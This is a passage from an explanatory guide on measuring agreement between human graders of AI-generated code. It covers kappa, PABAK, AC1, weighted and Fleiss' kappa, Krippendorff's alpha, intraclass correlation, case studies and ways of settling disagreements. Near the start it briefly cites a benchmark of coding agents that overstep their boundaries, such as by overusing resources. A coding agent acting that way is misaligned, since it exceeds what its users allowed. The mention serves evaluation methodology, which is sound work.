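Published results with similar agreement rates can differ just as sharply in kappa. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of their judgments, close to the engineers' 92.3%, but their overall kappa was 0.067, compared with 0.734 for the engineers. The experts had marked nearly everything as correct, and their agreement rate and kappa imply that they would have agreed roughly 92% of the time by chance.

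*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared language-model judges with human annotators and found near-zero and negative kappas for some kinds of violation. It attributes most of these low values to the rarity of those violations, which meant that a few disagreements could push observed agreement below chance. It also reports that the disagreements were mostly in runs with exceptionally long logs, where the judges may have failed to track how much the agent had used in total. If so, some of the low kappas reflected a real weakness in the judges.

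Whether a low kappa is misleading depends on how the verdicts will be used. In the last row of the table, each grader failed five programs, and they never failed the same one. If they were right about the 90 programs they both passed, the true pass rate is between 90% and 100%, which may be precise enough for an evaluator who only wants a pass rate. The verdicts are nearly useless to an evaluator who wants to know which programs are broken, and a kappa near zero describes them fairly.

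### Why better models lower kappa

As models improve, a larger share of their programs is acceptable, so kappa tends to fall even if the graders are just as accurate. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a formula for the size of this drop. Suppose two graders each reach the right verdict on 95% of both acceptable and unacceptable programs, and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 90.25% of programs and both are wrong on 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% however good the model is.

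| Programs that are truly acceptable | Observed agreement | Kappa | Fail verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.905 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 16% |

Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as the graders' skill. If a team kept the same two graders through several generations of models, kappa could drop from 0.81 to 0.14, and the team could wrongly conclude that the graders had become careless. For the same reason, comparing kappas from two studies with very different pass rates is a poor way to tell which had the better graders. A fixed target such as 0.8 also becomes harder to reach as the model improves.

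The last column shows why the drop still matters. When 99% of programs are acceptable, the graders see so few bad ones that most of their fail verdicts fall on good programs. A fail verdict is then much weaker evidence that a program is bad, even though the graders are as accurate as before.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring agreement on a more balanced set. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, recommends balancing the expected positive and negative cases when planning a reliability study. For AI-generated code, evaluators could double-grade extra programs that failed a test or came from a weaker model. The resulting kappa measures how well the graders separate good programs from bad ones in that set. It doesn't measure agreement on the strong model's output, and evaluators can't use the balanced set to estimate that model's pass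 rate.

### Two proposed replacements

Many researchers respond to a low kappa by reporting a different coefficient. The simplest is the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK), from a 1993 paper by Byrt, Bishop and Carlin. The statistics notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations* describe it and two indices from the same paper. The bias index is the difference between the graders' pass rates (0.005 for the engineers). The prevalence index is the difference between the share of programs that both graders pass and the share that both fail (0.648).

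For two possible verdicts, PABAK is simply twice the observed agreement minus one:

PABAK = 2 × 0.923 − 1 = 0.85

Kappa follows from PABAK and the two indices:

kappa = (PABAK − prevalence² + bias²) / (1 − prevalence² + bias²)

For the engineers, kappa is (0.846 − 0.420) / (1 − 0.420), or 0.734, leaving out the squared bias index because it is too small to matter. Setting the prevalence and bias indices to zero turns kappa into PABAK, so PABAK is the kappa the engineers would have had if they had agreed equally often but each passed half the cases.

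PABAK is therefore unaffected by lopsided pass rates, and it is 0.80 in every row of the table with 90% agreement. But it adds no information to observed agreement, which is easier to understand. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of demographic bias in economic guidance from language models, reports PABAK for people who checked translations. It omits kappa as uninformative because the checkers had accepted nearly everything, then describes the results as "almost perfect" agreement, a label for values above 0.80. Two people who each accepted a random 95% of the translations without reading them would agree on 90.5%, giving a PABAK of 0.81 and the same label.

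The same arithmetic applies to any rule that falls back on raw agreement when one answer dominates, such as the 90% threshold in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*. If 95% of items share a label, two people who assign labels at random in that proportion can be expected to meet that threshold.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. Gwet argues that kappa overcorrects because it treats every verdict as a possible guess, when graders are sure about most programs and guess on only a few. Gwet's model assumes that graders are right when they are sure and guess pass or fail with equal probability when they are not. Two graders therefore agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing.

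The difficulty is that nobody knows how often graders guess. Gwet estimates it from the average pass rate, p. Frequent coin flips would pull the pass rate toward 50%, so Gwet takes a lopsided pass rate as a sign of little guessing and uses 4p(1 − p) as the estimated chance that a guess is involved. Half of that is 2p(1 − p), which takes the place of chance agreement in the formula. The engineers' average pass rate is 0.824, so this quantity is 0.290:

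AC1 = (0.923 − 0.290) / (1 − 0.290) = 0.89

### The case for and against replacing kappa

In Gwet's main example, two raters both call 118 of 125 subjects positive and disagree on the other seven. Observed agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers such a low kappa very hard to justify for raters who agree so often. In simulations where 95% of subjects were positive and raters sometimes guessed, kappa was 32% to 60% below the true reliability on average, while AC1 was never more than about 2% off.

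Kappa also behaves oddly when one grader gives every item the same verdict. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, reports kappas of 0.000 for some sets where this happened. If one grader passes all 100 programs and the other passes 97, observed agreement is 0.97, but so is chance agreement, and kappa is zero. It would be zero whichever three programs the second grader had failed. If both graders pass everything, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined. The paper therefore reports observed agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which at least lets readers see how much they differ.

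Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the quantity Gwet subtracts, 2p(1 − p), isn't chance agreement. It is the probability that two graders with the same pass rate p disagree when they judge independently. In the DiagEval figures, chance agreement is 0.710, but AC1 subtracts the remaining 0.290. As pass rates move further from 50%, chance agreement rises, yet AC1 subtracts less for it.

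This can produce a high AC1 even when raters agree as rarely as possible. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each rate 90% of subjects positive and never agree on a negative, so they disagree on 20%, the most possible with those rates. Their kappa is −0.11, but their AC1 is 0.76. Graders who each pass a random 95% of programs without opening them would have an even higher expected AC1, about 0.90.

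They also discount Gwet's simulations, in which AC1 came closest to the "true" reliability, because Gwet defined that reliability with the same model of sure and guessing raters that produced AC1.

AC1's model of guessing also fits code grading rather badly. A grader who can't tell whether a program is correct, but knows that most of the AI-generated programs are, will probably lean toward passing it. Such guessing makes the pass rate more lopsided, yet AC1's estimate of guessing falls as the pass rate becomes more lopsided.

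For the two graders with 95% accuracy, the proportion of fail verdicts that are right falls from 95% to 16% as the share of acceptable programs rises from 50% to 99%. Over that range, kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.14, PABAK stays at 0.81, and AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. AC1 is therefore a misleading guide to whether readers can trust a fail verdict.

Kappa's critics are right that capable graders can produce a value near zero, and that readers often mistake it for a sign of incompetence. But replacing kappa with a coefficient that is high whenever failures are rare hides whether the graders agree on those failures. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a separate use. For pass-or-fail grading of code, it seems better to keep kappa, show the agreement on failures next to it, and treat AC1 or PABAK as optional.

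### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from a sample of programs has sampling error like any other estimate. An approximate standard error, which measures how much kappa would typically vary from sample to sample, is

standard error = √(observed × (1 − observed) / n) / (1 − chance)

where n is the number of programs that both graders judged. For the DiagEval table, the square root is 0.0104, and dividing by 0.290 gives 0.036. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.66 to 0.80.

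This formula treats chance agreement as if it were known exactly. In 1969, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a longer formula, which Gwet reproduces, that also allows for error in the pass rates. The longer formula gives 0.035 for these counts, so using the shorter one makes almost no difference.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of programs. If an evaluator double-graded 50 bill-splitting pages and found the same proportions as in the DiagEval table, kappa would still be 0.734, but the interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.99. Such a study couldn't distinguish mediocre agreement from nearly perfect agreement.

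Lopsided pass rates widen the interval as well, because the standard error has (1 − chance) in its denominator. For the three sets of 100 programs with 90% agreement, the approximate intervals are:

| Both pass | Both fail | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| 90 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.67 to 0.57 |

In the last set, if one grader had changed a single verdict from pass to fail to match the other grader's, kappa would have been 0.13 instead of −0.05.

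Even these wide intervals can be too narrow when failures are few. Gwet simulated subjects of whom 95% were positive and compared the actual variation in kappa with the variation that the longer formula predicted. The two nearly matched with 100 subjects, but with 20 the formula's typical standard error was about 0.18, while the actual one was about 0.39. A sample of 20 programs from a model with a 95% pass rate contains one bad program on average and often none, which gives any formula little information to work with.

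Related cases also make the interval too narrow. The DiagEval calculation treats the 662 cases as independent, although cases from the same project tend to pass or fail together. A better method is to draw whole projects at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and recompute kappa from all their cases. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values gives an interval that accounts for the grouping. For the DiagEval data, this interval would probably be wider than 0.66 to 0.80, but how much wider can't be calculated from the four counts alone.

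### Where the verbal labels come from

Papers often describe kappa values in words. Hong and colleagues, for instance, call a kappa of 0.734 "moderate-to-substantial agreement". The most common labels come from Landis and Koch's 1977 paper, *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a statistics textbook page, lists them next to Altman's 1991 adaptation.

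| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No label |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent terms for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients (a kappa of about 0.21) and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients (about 0.30). Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that 0.61 is good enough for any particular purpose.

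The labels also don't account for the pass rate. Agreement between the two graders with 95% accuracy would fall from "almost perfect" to "slight" as the model they were grading improved. The textbook page calls Altman's wording preferable but adds that neither version helps much in judging what an assessment means for patients. The same limit applies to code, since a kappa of 0.73 may be good enough for estimating a pass rate from hundreds of programs but is worrying if a single fail verdict is enough to discard a patch.

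Some researchers also apply the labels to AC1. According to Vach and Gerke, this practice goes back at least to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, and many others have followed it. AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, so the same verdicts get a better label. Vach and Gerke say that researchers should stop doing this, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice.

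### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table itself, filled in with the verdicts that graders gave before any discussion. Readers can use its four numbers to calculate every measure described here, including any that the evaluators left out. Kappa alone isn't enough to recover observed agreement, the pass rates or the direction of the splits.

The report should give both graders' pass rates next to the table, along with a coefficient and its 95% interval. The evaluators should choose the coefficient before seeing the results, because on a lopsided table they could otherwise pick whichever one looks best. When there are only a few failures, the counts are more informative than any coefficient. For example, if the report states that the graders failed seven programs between them and agreed on two of those failures, readers can see how little evidence the study has about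 failures.

"Cannot tell" verdicts need their own row and column, which makes the table three-by-three. Observed agreement is then the share of programs on the diagonal, and chance agreement is the sum of three products instead of two. Leaving out every program that either grader was unsure about would remove the hardest ones and make agreement look better than it was. Graded scales and larger groups of graders require other measures, such as weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

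A full account for DiagEval could read: "Two test engineers independently judged 662 cases. Both passed 520, both failed 91, the first alone failed 24 and the second alone failed 27. The first passed 82.6% of cases and the second passed 82.2%. They agreed on 92.3% of cases, with an agreement of 0.95 on passes and 0.78 on failures. Cohen's kappa was 0.73 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.80, not adjusted for cases that share a project)."

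## Measuring agreement on graded scales and among several graders

Suppose two graders score programs 0 (unusable), 1 (usable after repairs) or 2 (usable as delivered). If they give the same program a 2 and a 1, they differ about how much work remains, but if they give it a 2 and a 0, at least one of them has badly misjudged it. Cohen's kappa counts these disagreements equally, whereas a measure for graded scales should give the larger one more weight.

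Here are invented grades for 20 programs:

| | Second grader: 0 | Second grader: 1 | Second grader: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| First grader: 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| First grader: 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 8 | 20 |

The graders agree on 15 programs and are one grade apart on the other five.

### Weighted kappa

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the original measure by giving each kind of disagreement a weight that reflects how serious it is:

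weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / expected weighted disagreement)

The expected part comes from the graders' totals, as in ordinary kappa. The first grader gave five 0s and the second gave eight 2s, so by chance we would expect a 0 from the first and a 2 from the second on 5 × 8 / 20 = 2 programs. Doing the same for every combination of grades, we would expect the graders to differ by one grade on 9.4 programs and by two grades on 3.75.

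Linear weights grow in step with the distance between the grades, and quadratic weights grow with its square.

| Weights | One grade apart | Two grades apart | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 5 | 13.15 | 0.62 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16.9 | 0.70 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 4 | 5 | 24.4 | 0.80 |

The grades are the same in every row, but kappa rises with heavier weights because none of the disagreements were wide. If two of the five disagreements had been between a 0 and a 2, with each grader's totals unchanged, the unweighted kappa would still be 0.62, but the linear one would be 0.59 and the quadratic one 0.55.

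The choice of weights can change published figures by as much. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises on a five-point scale, and their agreement was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. The paper calls the first figure "moderate" and the second "substantial". For this reason, *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* advises against using the same verbal labels for every weighting scheme.

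Evaluators should therefore choose the weights before they see the grades and report which ones they used. Statistical advice differs on which to choose. *The impact of grey zones* cites a recommendation to use linear weights when reporting a single figure. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements matter more than others.

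Linear weights suit code grading because people often convert the grades to a pass rate. If only a 2 counts as a pass, the unweighted pass-or-fail kappa for the 20 programs is 0.68. If a 1 also counts, it is 0.73. The linear weighted kappa is a weighted average of these two figures, so it always falls between them. The quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80 is higher than both, so using it to support a pass rate would overstate the graders' agreement.

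A small disagreement can also matter a lot if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Three of the five disagreements are between a 1 and a 2, and if only a 2 passes, each is a full disagreement about whether the program is acceptable. An evaluator who reports a pass rate from graded scores should give the kappa at the chosen cut-off as well as the weighted kappa.

### Fleiss' kappa for several graders

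Cohen's kappa and its weighted version compare two graders. *Fleiss' kappa*, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, handles three or more. It starts from the share of pairs of graders who agree on each program. Here is another invented example, with three graders and one missing grade:

| Program | First grader | Second grader | Third grader | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
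| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | missing | 0 of 1 |

Fleiss' kappa allows different people to grade different programs, but every program must have the same number of grades, so program 5 has to be left out. On the other four, 8 of the 12 pairs of grades agree, a proportion of 0.667. Those programs received five 2s, five 1s and two 0s, so chance agreement is (5/12)² + (5/12)² + (2/12)² = 0.375. Fleiss' kappa is (0.667 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.47.

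The measure treats grades as unordered categories, so a disagreement between 0 and 2 counts the same as one between 1 and 2. This suits a question such as "What kind of bug is this?" better than it suits a quality scale.

### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha* copes with missing grades and with ordered scales. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which several people sort texts or images into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

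alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the five programs, the simplest version takes three steps.

1. Find the observed disagreement. Two-thirds of the pairs disagree on program 2, two-thirds on program 4, and none on the others. Averaging these shares, with each program weighted by its number of grades, gives (3 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3) / 14 = 0.286.
2. Find the expected disagreement. Put all 14 grades (five 2s, five 1s and four 0s) in a bag and draw two. There are 91 possible pairs, and 65 of them contain two different grades, so the expected disagreement is 65/91 = 0.714.
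3. Alpha is 1 − 0.286/0.714 = 0.60.

Alpha is higher than Fleiss' kappa here mainly because it can include program 5, on which both available graders agreed. Alpha would exclude a program with only one grade, since there would be no other grade to compare it with.

Alpha can allow for near misses by using a distance between two grades instead of only whether they match. With squared distances, a 0 and a 2 are four times as far apart as a 1 and a 2. The observed disagreement stays at 0.286 because every miss is by one grade, but the expected disagreement rises to 125/91 = 1.374, which raises alpha to 0.79. The ordinal version, for grades that have an order but no fixed spacing, bases the distance on how many of the grades given lie between the two. It also gives 0.79 here, but the versions often differ more. In Krippendorff's example, with four observers, 12 items and seven missing values,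 alpha is 0.743 for unordered categories, 0.815 for ordered ones and 0.849 with squared distances. A paper that reports alpha should therefore state which distance it used.

Missing grades are common when many people each judge a small part of a large set. *What is the ground truth?* (2021), a study of labels for audio clips, uses alpha for that reason. Missing grades are harmless if a grader ran out of time, but if graders skip the difficult programs, alpha rises, just as kappa does when "cannot tell" verdicts are left out.

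With two graders and a pass-or-fail scale, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa. Both are 0.73 for the 662 DiagEval cases, and a very high or very low pass rate lowers both. The two measures differ when one grader is stricter. In the earlier example of two graders who disagreed on 20 of 100 programs, kappa rose from 0.38 to 0.41 when all the disagreements went in one direction. Alpha is 0.38 either way, because it pools the grades without regard to who gave them. For the same reason, alpha can't show which grader is stricter, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, so a report should give each grader's average alongside it.

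Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, repeat Krippendorff's guidance that an alpha of at least 0.80 is satisfactory, values from 0.67 to 0.79 support only tentative conclusions, and lower values indicate unreliable data. This convention is stricter than Landis and Koch's, which would label a coefficient of 0.65 "substantial" rather than inadequate.

The calculator computes a confidence interval using the resampling method from the DiagEval example, but draws single programs instead of whole projects. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends this approach because agreement data tend to be small, irregular and incomplete, and no theoretical formula covers all such cases.

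### When an intraclass correlation fits better

When grades are measurements, such as a score out of 100 or an estimate of how many minutes a repair would take, an *intraclass correlation* fits better. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the programs rather than from differences between graders or random error.

*krippendorffsalpha* (2021) shows that alpha with squared distances is an intraclass correlation under the simplest statistical model. Using the correlation directly lets researchers choose among versions that measure different kinds of agreement. Suppose one grader gives three programs 60, 70 and 80, and another gives them 70, 80 and 90. The consistency version is 1, because the graders rank and space the programs identically. The absolute-agreement version is 0.67, because the second grader scores every program ten points higher.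 Consistency is enough for ranking programs that the same people graded, but a claim that the average program scores 75 needs absolute agreement.

An intraclass correlation can also describe the average of several graders' scores, which is more reliable than one grader's score. If the correlation is 0.5 for a single grader, it is 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75 for the average of three. Evaluators who publish one grader's scores should not report the correlation for the average.

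| What the graders produce | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail from two graders | Cohen's kappa, with the two-by-two table |
| Ordered grades from two graders | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| Unordered categories from three or more graders, none missing | Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered grades from three or more graders, or any grades with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha, with the distance stated |
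| Numerical scores | Intraclass correlation, with the version stated |

*On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* applied 20 coefficients to four data sets and found that the coefficients gave very different values for the same data.

### Twenty-eight graders with the same rubric

Alpha is the main measure in one of the most detailed studies of people grading whole programs, *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024). Messer, Brown and colleagues paid 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to grade predator-prey simulations that first-year students had written in Java. The graders were in seven groups of four, and each group had its own set of 40 programs. Everyone used the course's existing rubric to give letter grades, from F to A++, for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

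The paper's 2025 version reports these averages over the seven groups, using the ordinal form of alpha:

| Quality | Average alpha | Lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.45 |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| Documentation | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.21 |
| Readability | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.17 |

The average for elegance is just below 0.1 before rounding. No group came near 0.67 on any criterion, even though ordinal alpha penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Twenty-one of the graders had never graded before, but those with up to a year of experience agreed no better.

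Alpha may be low partly because the grades varied little. Most of the programs earned high grades, with only about 10% below a B−. Messer and colleagues therefore also calculated Gwet's AC2, the weighted form of AC1, which averaged about 0.6 for each of the four qualities. The two coefficients differ so much that the letter grades themselves are the best guide to how well the graders agreed. In the group that agreed most about correctness, all four graders gave the same grade to only two of the 40 programs. Both got an F, one because it contained only the starter code and the other because it didn't compile and, once repaired, crashed.

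Another program in that group received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It did everything the assignment required but opened three windows, one of which had no visible function. Two graders penalized this heavily, while the other two focused on what the students had added. The rubric could not resolve this disagreement because it separated middle grades with phrases such as "some tasks are incomplete" and "minor details".

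The widest split, with two Fs, an A and an A+, probably arose because the four graders were not grading the same program. When the researchers removed the students' names, they accidentally left in extra files that stopped some submissions from compiling. They told the graders to delete the files and regrade, but some may not have done so. A rubric can't fix this problem, but evaluators can avoid it by giving every grader an identical, working copy.

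### Do graders agree with themselves?

Messer and colleagues also tested whether each grader would give the same program the same grade twice. The graders received the programs in two batches of 20, two weeks apart, and one program from the first batch reappeared in the second under a new number. The graders knew that there might be near-duplicates, but 22 of the 28 didn't notice the repeated program.

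Of those 22, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Across all 28 graders, the average change was 1.79 steps for correctness, 1.57 for documentation, 1.36 for readability and 1.25 for elegance. One step is a difference such as that between a B and a B+. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

Each person regraded just one program, so these averages are rough. Correctness has both the highest alpha and the largest changes on regrading. This can happen because alpha allows for how widely the grades are spread and the average change doesn't.

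A test like this helps to explain low agreement between graders. If graders repeat their own grades but differ from each other, they are probably applying different standards, and a clearer rule could help. If they can't repeat their own grades, the rule may be too vague to apply consistently, or they may be rushing. An evaluator could hide ten repeated programs, with file names changed, in each grader's later batches and measure the grader's agreement with themselves in the same way as agreement between two graders. This study hid one repeat, which can reveal a problem but is too few to measure it.

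### From student programs to generated code

The figure of 0.2 comes from grading student programs, so it isn't an estimate for AI-generated code. The graders came from one university and had 14 grades to choose from. The assignment also rewarded originality and creativity, which people usually don't ask of a coding agent. A grading rule for generated code can be narrower than a course rubric, and graders who have practiced with it should agree more.

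Other features of the study do carry over to AI-generated code. Requests for whole applications are similarly open-ended, with no single reference solution, and capable models also produce mostly acceptable work. The study is good evidence that giving graders the same rubric is not enough to make them agree. Its graders disagreed about how much a minor fault matters and whether extra features make up for it, and people grading a model's program can just as easily disagree about both.

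*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for generated code from a benchmark of tasks rebuilt from real requests that people made to coding agents in June and July 2026. Two people with computing degrees and at least two years of development experience independently graded 56 generated programs from 0 to 2 on 11 qualities. They had revised the grade definitions between rounds to improve their agreement. A third person then reviewed each program, both sets of grades and the reasons for them, and assigned a reference grade.

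| Quality | Evidence the rubric requires | Kappa between the two graders | Their average kappa with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Running the program | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Interface and interaction | Running the program | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Time and memory use | Reading the code | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Information presentation | Running the program | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Architecture | Reading the code | 0.32 | 0.40 |
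| Data authenticity | Running the program | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Requirement implementation | Reading the code | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Feature richness | Reading the code | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Repair cost | Reading the code | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Robustness | Reading the code | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Readability | Reading the code | 0.00 | 0.15 |

These are ordinary kappas, so grades of 1 and 2 count as a full disagreement. The paper also gives a "weighted" average of 0.34, but its weights reflect how important each quality is. This average differs from Cohen's weighted kappa, which would probably be higher wherever most disagreements were by one grade.

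Kappa averages 0.46 for the four qualities that graders assess by running the program and 0.22 for the seven they assess by reading it. That fits the idea that people agree more about what they can observe, such as whether an application starts, than about what depends partly on taste, such as whether its code is readable. But kappa is only 0.31 for whether a program's data are genuine, which graders judge by running the program and working out where the numbers came from. With 56 programs, small differences between neighboring rows mean little.

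Low kappas for code quality could also result from a lack of variety in the grades. The kappa of zero for readability may only mean that one grader gave every program the same grade, in which case the two graders could still have agreed about most programs. When a language model later graded the benchmark's first attempts, they earned 82% to 96% of the maximum for code quality, compared with 59% to 82% for user experience. If the code quality grades for the 56 programs were similarly bunched near the top, kappa would be low even for careful graders. The three-by-three table for each quality would show how much of the difference comes from taste and how much from bunching, but the paper gives only the coefficients.

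In either case, a readability score from one of these graders is little help in telling which programs are more readable than others. Messer and colleagues also found the lowest agreement on readability. Robustness is more promising because graders can test it by running the code. The graders judged it by inspecting how the code handles errors, but they could have entered bad input and watched what happened, as the bill-splitting rule requires with its test of zero people.

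The third person set the reference grades after reading both graders' grades and reasons. As expected, both graders agreed more closely with the reference than with each other on every quality except feature richness, so those kappas don't show how closely a new grader would match the reference. On feature richness, the third person's grades were 0.70 points higher on average, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 2. Both original graders tended to grade lower than the third person, so their agreement with each other didn't reveal this gap.

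## Settling disagreements between graders

When two graders disagree about a program, evaluators usually need one final label for it. *Adjudication* turns the conflicting verdicts into that label, and the choice of procedure can change a pass rate by several percentage points.

In the DiagEval table, both engineers passed 520 of the 662 cases. In 51 others, one engineer passed the case and the other failed it.

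| Rule for the 51 split cases | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both engineers must pass the case | 520 of 662 | 78.5% |
| Leave split cases out | 520 of 611 | 85.1% |
| One pass is enough | 571 of 662 | 86.3% |

The pass rates under the strictest and most lenient rules differ by 7.7 points, the share of cases on which the engineers disagreed. Leaving out the split cases gives nearly the same pass rate as the lenient rule, because most of the remaining cases are passes, so it is not a neutral choice. Hong and colleagues instead had the split cases rerun and adjudicated in a second round. If that round changed only the split cases, the final pass rate must be between 78.5% and 86.3%.

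The rule can also determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose two graders review 100 programs from each model. They both pass 78 of the first model's programs and disagree on 4, and they both pass 75 of the second model's and disagree on 12. The first model leads 78% to 75% if both graders must pass a program, but the second leads 87% to 82% if one pass is enough. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule before they see the grades.

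### Store the first verdicts

Evaluators should save each grader's verdict and the reason for it before anyone discusses the program. They should record the final label in a separate column. If it overwrites the original verdicts, nobody can measure independent agreement or find out what label another rule for settling disagreements would have given.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 among its annotators before discussion. Kappa was 0.72 afterward, under a revised rule, but only the first figure measures independent agreement.

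Other researchers can also use stored verdicts. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark in seven programming languages, two annotators independently labeled each of 2,456 candidate tasks, then reviewed each other's work and settled on one label. The separate labels are public, so *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) could pick out the tasks the two had agreed on. Its counts imply that the annotators agreed on about 83% of the task descriptions and 86% of the tests.

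### Discussion to consensus

In a consensus discussion, the graders go through each disputed program, compare their reasons and agree on a label. This works well when one of them has missed something. In *User Misconceptions*, two disputes ended quickly because an annotator had overlooked words in a conversation. Others were about whether asking for an equation counted as "Algebra". Rereading couldn't settle that, so the researchers changed the rule.

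Graders should run a disputed program before they argue about it. If one of them failed a bill-splitting page and wrote down the bill and the result, the other can enter the same bill and compare the result. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) used mechanical checks of this kind to settle whether generated code still contained behavior that should have been removed. In four disputed cases, analysis of the code's structure showed that a human rater had missed a definition nested inside another one. According to a comment in the code, the behavior was gone, and a second reader could just as easily have believed it.

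The main risk of discussion is that graders defer to whoever is more senior or argues longer. In the program-repair study by Cai and colleagues, the two annotators settled their conflicts face to face with two other authors, who had more than nine and more than fifteen years of research experience. A label became final only when the annotators agreed. The senior authors could presumably help with difficult bugs, but the annotators may also have found it hard to keep disagreeing with them.

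One safeguard is to let graders change a verdict only if they write down the evidence that changed their mind. The stored verdicts also show who changed theirs. If the same grader did so in 18 of 20 disputes, that person either graded carelessly or deferred too easily, and the written evidence should help to show which.

### A third grader

A third grader can break the tie, with or without seeing the first two verdicts. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), which labeled the kinds of information in all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, a third author inspected both annotations and, when necessary, asked the annotators for their reasons. Reviewing the earlier verdicts is quick, and the third grader is unlikely to overlook a fault that someone has already found. However, they may side with the more persuasive note even when the other is correct.

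When the first two graders disagree often, the third grader's judgment can also determine many of the final labels. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two authors graded models' answers to security questions with kappas of 0.41 and 0.42, and the senior author resolved the discrepancies. Those kappas don't measure how reliable the senior author's judgments were.

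If the third grader doesn't see the earlier verdicts, the result is the same as a majority vote among three independent graders. Mixing some undisputed programs in with the disputed ones helps because a grader who knows that every program is disputed may hunt for a subtle fault in each. It also gives the evaluators a chance to catch mistakes that the first two graders shared.

Disputed programs tend to be hard to grade, so a third person who grades 95% of all programs correctly will probably be right less often about these. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, had two adjudicators judge some of the same cases to measure how well they agreed. Evaluators of code could do the same.

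Little direct evidence shows whether consensus or a third grader gives better labels. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared the two methods for labeling dividing cells in tumor images. The number of cells labeled as dividing differed by only 0.22%, and software trained and tested on each set of labels scored almost the same (0.790 and 0.791). The paper still warns that a third expert with different criteria could make labels less consistent. These results may not apply to code, where disagreements often come from a vague request.

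### Majority, strictest and most lenient verdicts

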